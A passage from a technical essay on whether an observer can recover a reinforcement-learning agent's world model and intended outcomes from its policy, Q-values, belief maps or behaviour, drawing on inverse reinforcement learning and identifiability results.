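Theorem 1 guarantees a more accurate model as the goals get deeper, provided that the agent's failure rate stays below 1. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of agents can't meet this condition at every depth. The class consists of deterministic, suboptimal agents that choose by the current state and the goal, without using the history. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which such an agent exceeds that rate. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, but it means that the accuracy guaranteed for such an agent's model is limited by the depth of the goals the agent can handle.

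Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They prove that an agent must have an accurate estimate of a transition if it does well on goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In one comparison at n = 100, their bound on the error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original theorem. However, to find out which transitions the agent knows, they need the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them from a simulator or logs.

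They also tried this in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When sent to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in a loop.

For questions of intent, it matters which parts of the model are accurate. Someone investigating an accident wants to know whether the agent could foresee that particular harm. Serious harms are often rare, and a competent agent is least likely to need to learn rare transitions, so showing that it has a good model overall doesn't show that it expected the accident.

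Research on generative models, which learn to continue sequences such as text or lists of moves, gives another reason for caution. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. Each true world was a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states in which the current state and the input determine the next state. Earlier tests had suggested that the generative models had captured the structure of these worlds well. Vafa and colleagues based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which treats two sequences as leading to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. For example, two routes to the same street corner should leave the same onward routes open. By these tests, the implicit world models were much less coherent than they had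 seemed, and the generative models could fail when used for slightly different tasks.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and co-authors, introduces a test of what a model tends to assume when it has little data. The researchers repeatedly train the model on small artificial datasets that fit some theory of the world, then check whether its extrapolations match the theory. The test is designed to detect cases such as a system that might predict planetary orbits accurately without tending to assume Newton's laws. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences to look for such faults. It also cites earlier evidence that OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, has a fragmented model of the game.

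None of this refutes Theorem 1. The generative models were trained to predict sequences, and nobody had shown that they could achieve the required range of goals. The theorem would lead one to expect systems with incoherent models to fail on related tasks, as these did. Vafa and colleagues' findings do undermine the common assumption that a system that performs well on familiar tasks must have a good world model. Newer systems may well have more coherent models, but someone would have to test them.

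### A model that the agent may not use

Suppose an engineer trains a new Q-learner in the altered corridor, with the goal and the history as part of its input. Its table has rows for different combinations of goal, history and cell. If the learner becomes good enough at the either-or goals, then by Theorem 1 the table contains a world model, and an observer can compare the rows for different values of k to work out that A succeeds about 70% of the time in cell 3.

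The Q-learner still looks up only one row at a time. When the engineer tells it to reach cell 5, it finds the row for that goal and presses the button with the higher score. It doesn't use the rows from which the observer recovered the 70%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some model-free networks, but they found them by examining the networks, and the theorem couldn't have revealed them.

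People who think intent requires a model inside the agent can therefore accept the theorem without accepting that every general agent has intentions. Their better argument was that an expectation must be able to guide the agent's choice. A model that exists only as a pattern across thousands of separate rows doesn't guide any single choice, even if it took a lot of learning to produce. A large network is less likely to work this way, because it would have to store an enormous number of answers separately, but this is a guess about how networks save space and not part of the proof.

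The model that the observer recovers may also differ from the agent's beliefs. Theorem 1 concerns the real environment, while intent depends on what the agent expects, as in the fake bomb example. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally *according to that model*. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to show whether model-free agents have one.

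The recovered model may also lack some of the causal detail that definitions of intent need. It gives the probability of each complete next state but doesn't show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If entering cell 4 and the squeak always happen in the same step, the transition probabilities don't show whether the agent's arrival causes the squeak. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that adapt to enough changes in their environment must learn a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

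### Environment, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues present their result as the third side of a triangle whose corners are the environment, the goal and the policy. Given any two, one can look for the third:

| Known | Sought | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Environment and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | Environment | The procedure behind Theorem 1 |

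Identifying an agent's intent means inferring its goal, which requires knowing the environment as well as the policy. Theorem 1 supplies the environment only if the goal is already known, so it doesn't help someone who has only the policy.

An observer could give an agent that follows instructions a series of goals, recover its world model from its choices, and then use that model to work out what the agent is pursuing when nobody has told it what to do. This would be valuable if the training environment no longer existed, or if the agent understood its surroundings better than the observer did. Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to check the plans of capable agents in a similar way.

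The method depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives. An agent that likes pressing A and ignores the either-or goals will press A first for every value of k, and the observer will conclude that the faulty button almost never works. She could discover the mistake by watching the button, but then she would be using her own knowledge of the corridor. Lu and colleagues prove that for any agent that does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as doing well. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the agent is pursuing the goal she gave it with a mistaken picture of the world, or pursuing a different goal with an accurate one.

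## What a trained value function reveals about intended outcomes

An observer who can inspect a trained agent's internals has more evidence than its behaviour alone. The Q-learner's table lists the value the agent learned for each press, including presses it never makes. If the observer could infer from those values what the agent was trying to achieve, they would not need a model of the corridor to identify its intent.

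Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that a trained value function can't reveal the outcomes an agent intends. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intent, and complain that most explanations of reinforcement learning instead point to whatever in the present situation triggered an action. They want to know the intended outcome, meaning the chain of events that the agent expects to follow from an action and that leads it to prefer that action. Mathematically, this is the agent's implicit estimate of p(sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, aₜ, π) for every n above zero, which is the probability of being in each state n steps later if the agent takes action aₜ now and then follows its policy π.

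### Two paths with the same value

The argument rests on a small example. An agent chooses to go up or down, then chooses again, and the episode ends. Rewards are undiscounted, and the first move gives none. Going up twice or down twice gives a reward of 2, and going once in each direction gives 1. A fully trained agent therefore assigns a value of 2 to both first moves, and someone who sees only those values can't tell which path the agent expects to follow.

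From this example they derive Theorem 1: if an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can recover the intended outcome, because the values are ambiguous. They add that it would not help to train a second program to predict an agent's behaviour from how earlier agents with similar scores behaved.

The theorem is stronger than what the example proves. If the corridor had a third button that did exactly what A does, there would be many optimal policies, but they would all take the same route to cell 5, so there would be no different routes to confuse. The theorem also doesn't apply to the corridor as it stands, because with a discount factor of 0.9 the corridor's only optimal policy is to press A everywhere.

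An observer with access to the environment can also resolve most of the ambiguity. If she knows that going up leads to the upper position, she can look up the agent's scores there, see that it would go up again, and follow the path to the end. She still doesn't know which first move the agent will make, but she can find out by watching it or by reading how the program breaks ties. The example shows only that a score doesn't specify a path without a map of the environment.

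### The same table in a different corridor

A more general argument doesn't need ties. Take any table of scores Q and any world model P′, true or false, and define a reward for each action as follows:

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P′(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, ·)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and an exit has value zero. Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for a world with transition probabilities P′ and reward r′. When γ is below 1, only one table can satisfy that equation, because a sweep of value iteration leaves every solution unchanged but shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its size, so two solutions cannot differ. For any P′, then, Q is the optimal table for an agent whose world follows P′ and whose reward is r′.

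Researchers already use this rearrangement to learn from human demonstrations and preferences. *IQ-Learn* (2021) and *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) both prove that, for a fixed policy, reward functions and value functions correspond one-to-one. Both methods can therefore learn the values directly and work out the rewards afterwards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also relies on the calculation being reversible when the discount factor is below 1. All these results take the environment's transition probabilities as given, and the algebra works even if those probabilities are wrong.

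Suppose an observer finds the Q-learner's table and wrongly believes that A moves the agent left and B moves it right. In cell 3, A is worth 0.9 and would lead to cell 2, where the best score is 0.81. The reward for that press would have to be 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171. The same calculation for every press gives these rewards:

| Cell | A, true wiring | B, true wiring | A, swapped | B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
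| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0729 | −0.0729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1539 | −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.171 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With the swapped wiring, the table describes an agent that heads for cell 1 and stays there. Each press of A against the wall gives a reward of 0.0729, so an endless series of presses is worth 0.0729 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.729, which is the score in the table. In cell 4, the agent passes up an immediate reward of 0.81 for exiting, because walking back to cell 1 and staying there is worth 1. The observer would conclude that the agent wants to remain in the corridor, and every number in the table would be consistent with her conclusion.

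She also couldn't find the goal by looking for the cell with the highest score. Cell 4 has the highest score under both wirings, but the agent leaves it immediately in both cases.

An agent that keeps only a policy reveals even less about its intended outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that fitting a policy doesn't identify a unique reward function without an extra assumption, such as fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. The ambiguity remains even for someone who knows how the environment works.

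### How far simplicity can replace a model

Explaining the table takes eight different rewards under the swapped wiring but only one under the true wiring, so an observer without a model might look for the wiring that makes the agent's goal simplest. This works well at first. If pressing A in cell 1 gives no reward, its score of 0.729 must come entirely from the next cell, whose best score must be 0.729 / 0.9 = 0.81. Only cell 2 has that best score. Leaving aside wirings that involve chance, the observer can work out where seven of the eight presses lead this way, without seeing the corridor.

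The exception is A in cell 4. Its score of 1 could come from the next cell alone only if that cell were worth 1.11, and no cell is worth that much. This press must therefore pay something, but the amount depends on where it leads:

| A in cell 4 leads to | Reward for the press | What the agent would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| The exit | 1 | Leaving the corridor |
| Cell 4 | 0.1 | Staying in cell 4 and collecting the reward repeatedly |
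| Cell 3 | 0.19 | Going back and forth between cells 3 and 4 |
| Cell 2 | 0.271 | Going round cells 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cell 1 | 0.3439 | Walking the length of the corridor over and over |

All five wirings have a single rewarded press and produce the same table. Favoring the simplest wiring recovers everything about the corridor except the result of the press that matters most to the agent's intent.

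The observer could sensibly guess that A probably moves the agent right in cell 4 because it does so everywhere else, but this is a guess about how corridors work, and so a small piece of a world model. Her preference for a single reward also depends on how engineers usually set up training. If they had given a small negative reward for every press, as many do to encourage speed, every press would have a nonzero reward under the true wiring. She also needs the right discount factor. If she guessed 0.8 when the engineers had used 0.9, all eight presses would appear to be rewarded under the true wiring.

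Knowing the rewards would help her more. If she knew that A in cell 4 gives a reward of 1, she could conclude that nothing of value follows it and that the episode probably ends there. This inference is the third side of Richens and colleagues' triangle, where the goal and the agent's learned responses reveal the environment. Even this inference would fail in Yau and colleagues' example, because both middle positions have a value of 2. Someone who already knows what training rewarded also has much less need to infer the agent's intent from its table.

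### Keeping a record during training

Yau and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to be collected while the agent trains. Their remedy is a "belief map", H, which the program learns alongside the scores. For each state and action, the map has a row giving the expected number of later visits to every other pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The program updates it after each step:

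H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a row with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and a\* is the action with the highest score in the next state. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update, except that it counts visits instead of adding up rewards. It uses the next state, s′, before the learner discards it.

In the corridor, the finished row for pressing A in cell 3 has a 1 for that press and a 0.9 for pressing A in cell 4. The row for pressing B in cell 3 has a 1 for that press, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for pressing A in cells 2, 3 and 4. Comparing the two rows shows that B leads to the same place by a longer route. The map has no entry for cell 5, because the agent never acts there, so an engineer would have to add one.

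Theorem 2 states that each score, or Q-value, is the sum of the entries in its row of the map, each multiplied by the reward for that entry's state and action. For B in cell 3, the only rewarded press is A in cell 4, so the sum is 0.729 × 1 = 0.729, which matches the table. The proof is by induction. If the map and the scores start at zero, they agree initially. Each update mixes the old row with the new visit and the next row in the same proportions as it mixes the old score with the new reward and the next score, so they continue to agree. This requires each state and action to have a fixed reward. If the map starts with random numbers, it may not agree with the scores at first, but it still converges to the right counts.

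The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because only the entry for A in cell 4 affects the sum in the corridor. Every other entry could be wrong and the agreement would still hold. The better reason to trust the map is that the program built it from the same steps as the scores.

The map also records everything the agent can expect, which includes more than it intends. A row includes the visit to cell 4 whether or not the floor squeaks there, just as both of Bratman's pilots expect the children to die. Multiplying a row by the rewards identifies the outcomes that gave the action its value, but removes the means as well as the side effects, since cells 2 and 3 carry no reward either.

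### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tried the method on three standard tasks. In one, a simplified game of blackjack, they trained an agent on 500,000 hands in which it could only take another card or stop. When the agent held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for taking a card showed that the agent expected to continue until it had a high total. The map had a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

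Yau and colleagues trained another blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and it played badly. When it held 7 and the dealer showed 5, its map gave a higher chance of eventually going bust after taking a card than the well-trained agent's map did. They say this is why the agent stopped early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the agent must have associated the danger with cards it would take later.

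This is the strongest case for the belief map. An observer who simulated the game with a proper deck would see the agent stop early but would misjudge what it had learned to expect, and might conclude that it didn't care about winning. The map exposes the mistake because it comes from the hands the agent trained on. But this doesn't quite show that someone has to build the map during the original training. If the recorded hands still exist, an engineer who knows the learning rule could repeat the training and build it then.

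In the second task, cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The simulation contains no randomness, so repeating it from the same start always gives the same path. The agent's map was much less certain because the agent sees only which of 162 rough categories the cart and pole are in, and small differences within a category can lead to very different results. The map therefore shows how much the agent could have expected given what it sees, rather than what will happen in the simulation.

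The third task is to drive a taxi around obstacles, pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Early in a journey, the map showed several possible routes overlaid, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi moved, these narrowed to the shortest remaining path. In one comparison, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good, an actual instance of the tie in Theorem 1. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

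Yau and colleagues also used neural networks for the scores and the map in the last two tasks. Theorem 2 doesn't cover these networks because they start from random numbers, but the taxi maps looked similar, though fuzzier. Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that the tabular maps reproduced the scores, but they judged what the maps revealed about intent by looking at pictures.

Size is another limitation. The cartpole table has 324 scores, one for each category and action, while a full map has 324 × 324, or 104,976, entries. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a few human concepts instead of every state. The explanation for a chess program's move could then be that it expects to pin a knight later.

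### Why the map is less than a world model

The belief map closely resembles the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The successor representation is a learned record of how often the agent can expect to visit each state if it keeps to its current policy. Dayan used it to help agents learn, while Yau and colleagues use the belief map to explain scores, so they make sure that the map and the scores agree.

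Both records depend on the policy. Each row of the corridor map describes one press followed only by presses of A. Suppose an engineer removes the exit reward and adds a reward of 1 for pressing B in cell 1. From cell 2, a planner would calculate that it can move to cell 1 and then receive this reward with every press of B. These rewards have a total discounted value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 from cell 1, so the planner would value the first press at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The map gives that press a value of zero because its row includes only presses of A after the agent reaches cell 1.

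The map also merges visits that happen at different times. An entry of 0.81 could mean a visit that is certain to happen in two steps or a 90% chance of a visit in one step. If someone rewires a button, every row that involves that button is out of date until the agent relearns that row, whereas a planner only has to correct one entry in its world model.

An observer can still infer more from the finished map than its rows show directly. If she takes the row for B in cell 3, removes that press and divides the rest by 0.9, she gets exactly the row for A in cell 2, so B must lead from cell 3 to cell 2. Doing the same for A in cell 4 leaves nothing, so that press must end the episode. She can therefore work out where each press leads from a complete and accurate map, but not from the Q-table.

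The agent doesn't use the map, however. It chooses by its scores, so deleting the map would not change any of its presses. People who think that an expectation must guide an agent's choices will say that the map records what the Q-learner's training would have justified it in expecting, not what it actually expects.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that Yau and colleagues' maps don't show when things will happen. Their own method predicts a chosen outcome separately for each future step. If the outcome is leaving the corridor, the predictions for pressing A in cell 1 are 0, 0, 0, 1, and those for pressing B are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The comparison explains why the agent chooses A, since B delays the exit by one step.

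The method works on a finished policy, so it needs no records from training. It learns from further experience in the environment without building a one-step predictive model, because small errors in such a model accumulate over a long simulation. But it still needs the environment or data from it, and a person has to choose which outcomes to predict.

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) alter the agent's value estimator so that it predicts each of the next few rewards separately. These predictions show when the agent expects a reward, but not what it expects to bring about. A Q-learner trained with a bell in place of an exit would predict the same rewards as one trained with the exit.

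### Explaining an agent by watching it act

Some methods don't use the agent's scores. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) explains agents whose program, rewards and training are unknown. An observer records the agent's behavior and describes each situation in a few readable terms, such as "holding soup" or "pot finished". She then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and how often each next situation follows. The policy graph built from these counts contains estimates of the agent's policy and of p(s′ | s, a), so she has built a world model without looking inside the agent.

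She also has to suggest what the agent might want. A "desire" consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire in them, such as handing over soup at the serving counter. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability, calculated from the graph, that the agent will fulfil it. She attributes the intention only when this probability passes a threshold, which the main tests set at 0.5.

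Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes and proposed three desires: to start cooking, to continue cooking and to serve. In one kitchen, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and they estimated from the graph a 91% chance that it would fulfil the intention. In another kitchen, they could attribute an intention only about 15% of the time to the agents that mostly delivered soup.

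A probability of success isn't quite the same as an intention, however. For about 80 steps in one game, the graph attributed no intention to an agent while both pots were full of soup and its partner hadn't passed it the plate it needed. A human cook waiting for a plate would still intend to serve the soup. In fewer than 0.1% of situations, the method also attributed intentions to an agent that pressed buttons at random, because random presses in those situations were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. In the corridor, the method would treat the squeak as intended from cells 1 to 3 if the observer had listed the squeak as a desire.

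The list of desires matters just as much for autonomous vehicles. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The method could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance that the car would fulfil it. Most of these intentions were to stay in lane.

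In one recording, another vehicle cut in and the car braked. The graph's best explanation was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the car's intention to move left, by 0.008. The car probably braked to avoid a collision, but that wasn't among the aims the researchers had listed. They had also listed undesirable aims, such as ignoring a stop sign, which the graph attributed to the car 3.2% of the time. That attribution was based on the car's failure to brake, so it couldn't distinguish ignoring a sign from not seeing it.

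These results support the view that an observer can explain an agent using her own model, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues stress that their explanations depend on having p(s′ | s, a). But the graph has gaps wherever the agent doesn't go. If the agent never presses B, the observer can't explain why it avoids B without experimenting with the button or consulting the training record.

### Explanations from the agent's own world model

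An agent trained with a world model offers another source of explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3, which learns to predict what follows each action and trains its policy on those predictions. The paper adds a reverse model, which learns from the same experience played backwards. When a user asks why the agent didn't take a certain action, the reverse model generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to take it.

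The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple game, using odd ingredients such as lava, and deliberately left them unable to cope with change. They then removed, moved or blocked objects, so that the agents failed or took a poor route. Seventy people watched videos of these attempts and tried to pick what had changed from 16 combinations of object and event. Those who also saw the generated pictures were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who saw only the videos. The pictures helped most when an essential object had moved, raising the share of correct answers from 33.33% to 86.49%. They helped less when a non-essential object was missing, when only 27.03% of people who saw them answered correctly.

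The study measured whether people could find the cause of a failure, not whether they could identify an intended outcome. The pictures show what the agent's training had prepared it for. They aren't a record of its reasoning, because DreamerV3 doesn't search through its model before each action. Like the belief map, they preserve information from training that the finished policy doesn't display.

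Singh and colleagues argue that it would be hard for an explainer trained separately from the agent to provide the same insights, but they compared their pictures only with having no pictures. The scenario with the moved object suggests why they may be right. An accurate map of the altered kitchen would show where the object is now, but showing where the agent had learned to find it would require something learned from the agent's training.

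## Inferring an agent's goal when its beliefs are unknown

An agent's actions depend on both what it wants and what it expects those actions to do, so inferring its goal from its actions requires an assumption about its expectations. Most methods assume that the agent knows how its world works, which lets the observer use an accurate model of that world. If the agent is mistaken, the observer can then infer the wrong goal. For example, when someone pushes a door that only opens when pulled, an observer who assumes they know how the door works could conclude that they want to keep it shut, when they are trying to get through.

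In inverse planning, a method from cognitive science, the observer works out how an agent would act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals make the observed actions most likely. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the observer looks for a reward function that the agent's policy would maximise. Because people rarely act optimally, many versions assume "noisy rationality", in which an action's probability is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value, as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure with β set to 1. An action worth 1 more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely.

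### Why one environment leaves many goals possible

Ng and Russell found a simple test for whether a reward function fits an optimal policy π in a known environment. For every action a, it must satisfy:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a give the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that replacing the policy's action with action a never leads to states with a higher average value.

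A reward of zero everywhere always passes the test, because both sides are then zero. An agent with this reward is indifferent between pressing A and not pressing it, so observing its behavior can never rule the reward out.

More plausible rewards also fit the agent's behavior. In the corridor, suppose the exit is worth 1 and each squeak in cell 4 also has some value. If a squeak is worth less than about 0.21, pressing A is still best in every cell. Above that, the agent would do better to step back and make the floor squeak again. An observer who sees only presses of A can't tell whether the squeak is a side effect or a small part of the goal.

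Shaping terms can disguise the goal further. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state but must be zero at the exit. Along any route, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every action in a given state loses the same amount of value and the actions keep their ranking. If Φ is 0.5 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere, the agent gets 0.45 for entering cell 4 and only 0.5 for leaving by the exit. Pressing A in cell 3 is still worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Someone who took these rewards literally would think the agent cares almost as much about reaching cell 4 as about getting out, but it would act the same as before.

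### Letting the observer choose the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn by watching the same agent in several environments. They set aside differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a positive number only changes the units, and adding the same amount to every state's reward gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are thus equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The addition leaves behaviour unchanged only if episodes never end. For example, adding 1 to every reward in the corridor would make leaving worth 2 and staying inside forever worth 10.

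Apart from these differences, if the agent cares about something, an observer who fully controls the environment can find the reward of every state as precisely as she likes. To find the best state, she arranges the states in pairs. In each pair, one button keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the other state, so its choice shows which it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way.

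She then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. One button keeps the agent there, and the other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the agent switches buttons gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Since she can test all the states at once, 30 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 1,024 states to within 0.001. Richens and colleagues' procedure does the reverse, using known goals and the agent's choices between bets to find unknown probabilities.

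Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also considered an observer who can only build walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and square y lies on that path, the agent might also like y. A maze that puts x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 could reveal that the agent sometimes prefers y. Amin and Singh proved that an observer can do nearly as well as possible by always choosing the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions.

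One test used a 10 × 10 grid in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. It covered 100 different single mazes and various settings for the method that estimated the rewards. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtained a similar result for agents whose choices are noisy in a known way. An observer can determine such an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Noise helps because the agent picks worse actions less often, so the observer can infer how much worse an action is from how often the agent picks it.

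Amin and Singh avoid the problem of shaping terms because they attach rewards only to states. If rewards can depend on the move from one state to another, shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, so no experiment of this kind could detect it.

A more serious limitation is that the agent has to know how each new environment works. A planner would need a new map each time. A Q-learner would need retraining, so the experiments would reveal what its training rewards, which the engineer running the training already knows.

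### An agent with the wiring backwards

Suppose an agent in cell 3 presses A. It may know the wiring and want to reach cell 5, or it may have the wiring backwards and want to reach cell 1. The test questions in *MMToM-QA* (2024) include everyday cases of the same ambiguity, where someone is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object she seems to be looking for. She may wrongly believe it's inside, or she may be looking for something else.

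The observer can treat the goal and the belief as two unknowns and infer them together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for this, though its own calculations assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly. If the observer can see which cell the agent is in, and T stands for the wiring that the agent believes in, the calculation is:

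P(g, T | actions) ∝ P(g, T) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, g, T)

An observer who can see each state needs the agent's model of the world to infer its goal. The observer needs the true model of the world only to predict what the agent will actually bring about.

However, she can't infer both the goal and the belief from the presses alone. Suppose she thinks the two goals are equally likely and gives a 90% chance that the agent knows the wiring. After several presses of A, she will be about 90% confident that it wants cell 5. That confidence comes entirely from her assumption about the agent's belief, and a thousand more presses wouldn't change it, because they are equally likely under both explanations.

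Other observations can separate the two readings if the agent is a planner that corrects its map when it sees a mistake:

| What the observer does | Wants cell 5, knows the wiring | Wants cell 1, has it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it see where each press leads | Keeps pressing A | Switches to B |
| Shows it the correct wiring | Keeps pressing A | Switches to B |
| Offers to carry it to either end | Chooses cell 5 | Chooses cell 1 |
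| Instructs it to go to cell 5 | Presses A | Presses B |
| Secretly swaps the buttons | Presses A, then switches to B | Presses A and continues |

Suppose the observer tells the agent to go to cell 5 before it has seen where any press leads, and the agent presses B. If the agent follows instructions but presses a button it didn't intend 5% of the time, the probability that it has the wiring backwards rises from 10% to 68%. A second press of B raises it to 98%. The observer can then conclude that the agent's earlier presses of A were attempts to reach cell 1.

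These tests don't work on a Q-learner with a fixed table, which keeps pressing A in all of them. If a Q-learner is still learning and eventually switches to B after the swap, only its scores have changed, even though the switch looks like the correction of a false belief. As the swapped corridor showed, one set of scores can fit several combinations of wiring and reward, so the new scores could equally belong to an agent with a different goal.

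An observer who says the Q-learner "believes" in whatever wiring best explains its presses is choosing that belief to fit the goal she already attributes to it, and nothing in its Q-table could prove her wrong.

### Separating goals from decision procedures

Every test in the table assumes that the agent tries to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a decision procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The procedure includes all the agent's biases and errors. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some procedure turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a procedure can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

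This is a deeper problem than the one Amin and Singh solved. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, so watching it for longer can't help. In the corridor, all of these descriptions fit:

| Reward | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching cell 5 | Choose the best plan |
| −1 for reaching cell 5 | Choose the worst plan |
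| Nothing | Press A whatever the reward |
| 1 for each press of A | Take the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each press of A | Take the lowest immediate reward |

Choosing the simplest description does not reliably identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Any description that fits can generate the policy with a short extra instruction, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three kinds in the table need little more than the policy plus a short rule, so they are always among the simplest. Turning a sensible description into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so a helper who relied on simplicity would have no good reason to open the exit for the agent instead of locking it.

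Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible description of a human is much more complex than these strange ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of the questions. This claim about complexity is only a conjecture, and the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on it. That problem does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description is one character long.

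Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If we count computing time as well as length, "nothing matters, press A" is still among the simplest descriptions. Requiring the reward and the procedure to be about equally complex would still allow one strange description for half the states and a different one for the rest.

People still judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. It would be odd for an observer to avoid such assumptions. Even the modest assumption that an agent usually pursues its goals rules out the reversed goal.

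Another reply is to look inside the agent. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls, although Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. If Alice is a program, her code could show which estimate of her chance of winning she uses and whether she calls when it is high or low. This works only if the program has a variable that really represents the chance of winning, not just one labelled that way. The Q-learner has nothing comparable.

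The theorem is less troubling for artificial agents than for people, because engineers often know the decision procedure. The Q-learner's code, for example, picks the action with the highest score. But those scores depend on the learning rule and the corridor where the agent learned, as well as on the reward, so the engineer can rule out the strange descriptions only by using what she knows about the training.

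### Estimating goals and believed dynamics together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for inferring an agent's reward function, its beliefs about the effects of its actions, and the actual effects. The method looks for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. The agent's choices depend on its rewards and beliefs, while the outcome of each choice depends only on the real environment. Choices can therefore provide information about transitions that never appear in the data. For instance, if an agent avoids a short cut, it probably expects the short cut to go badly.

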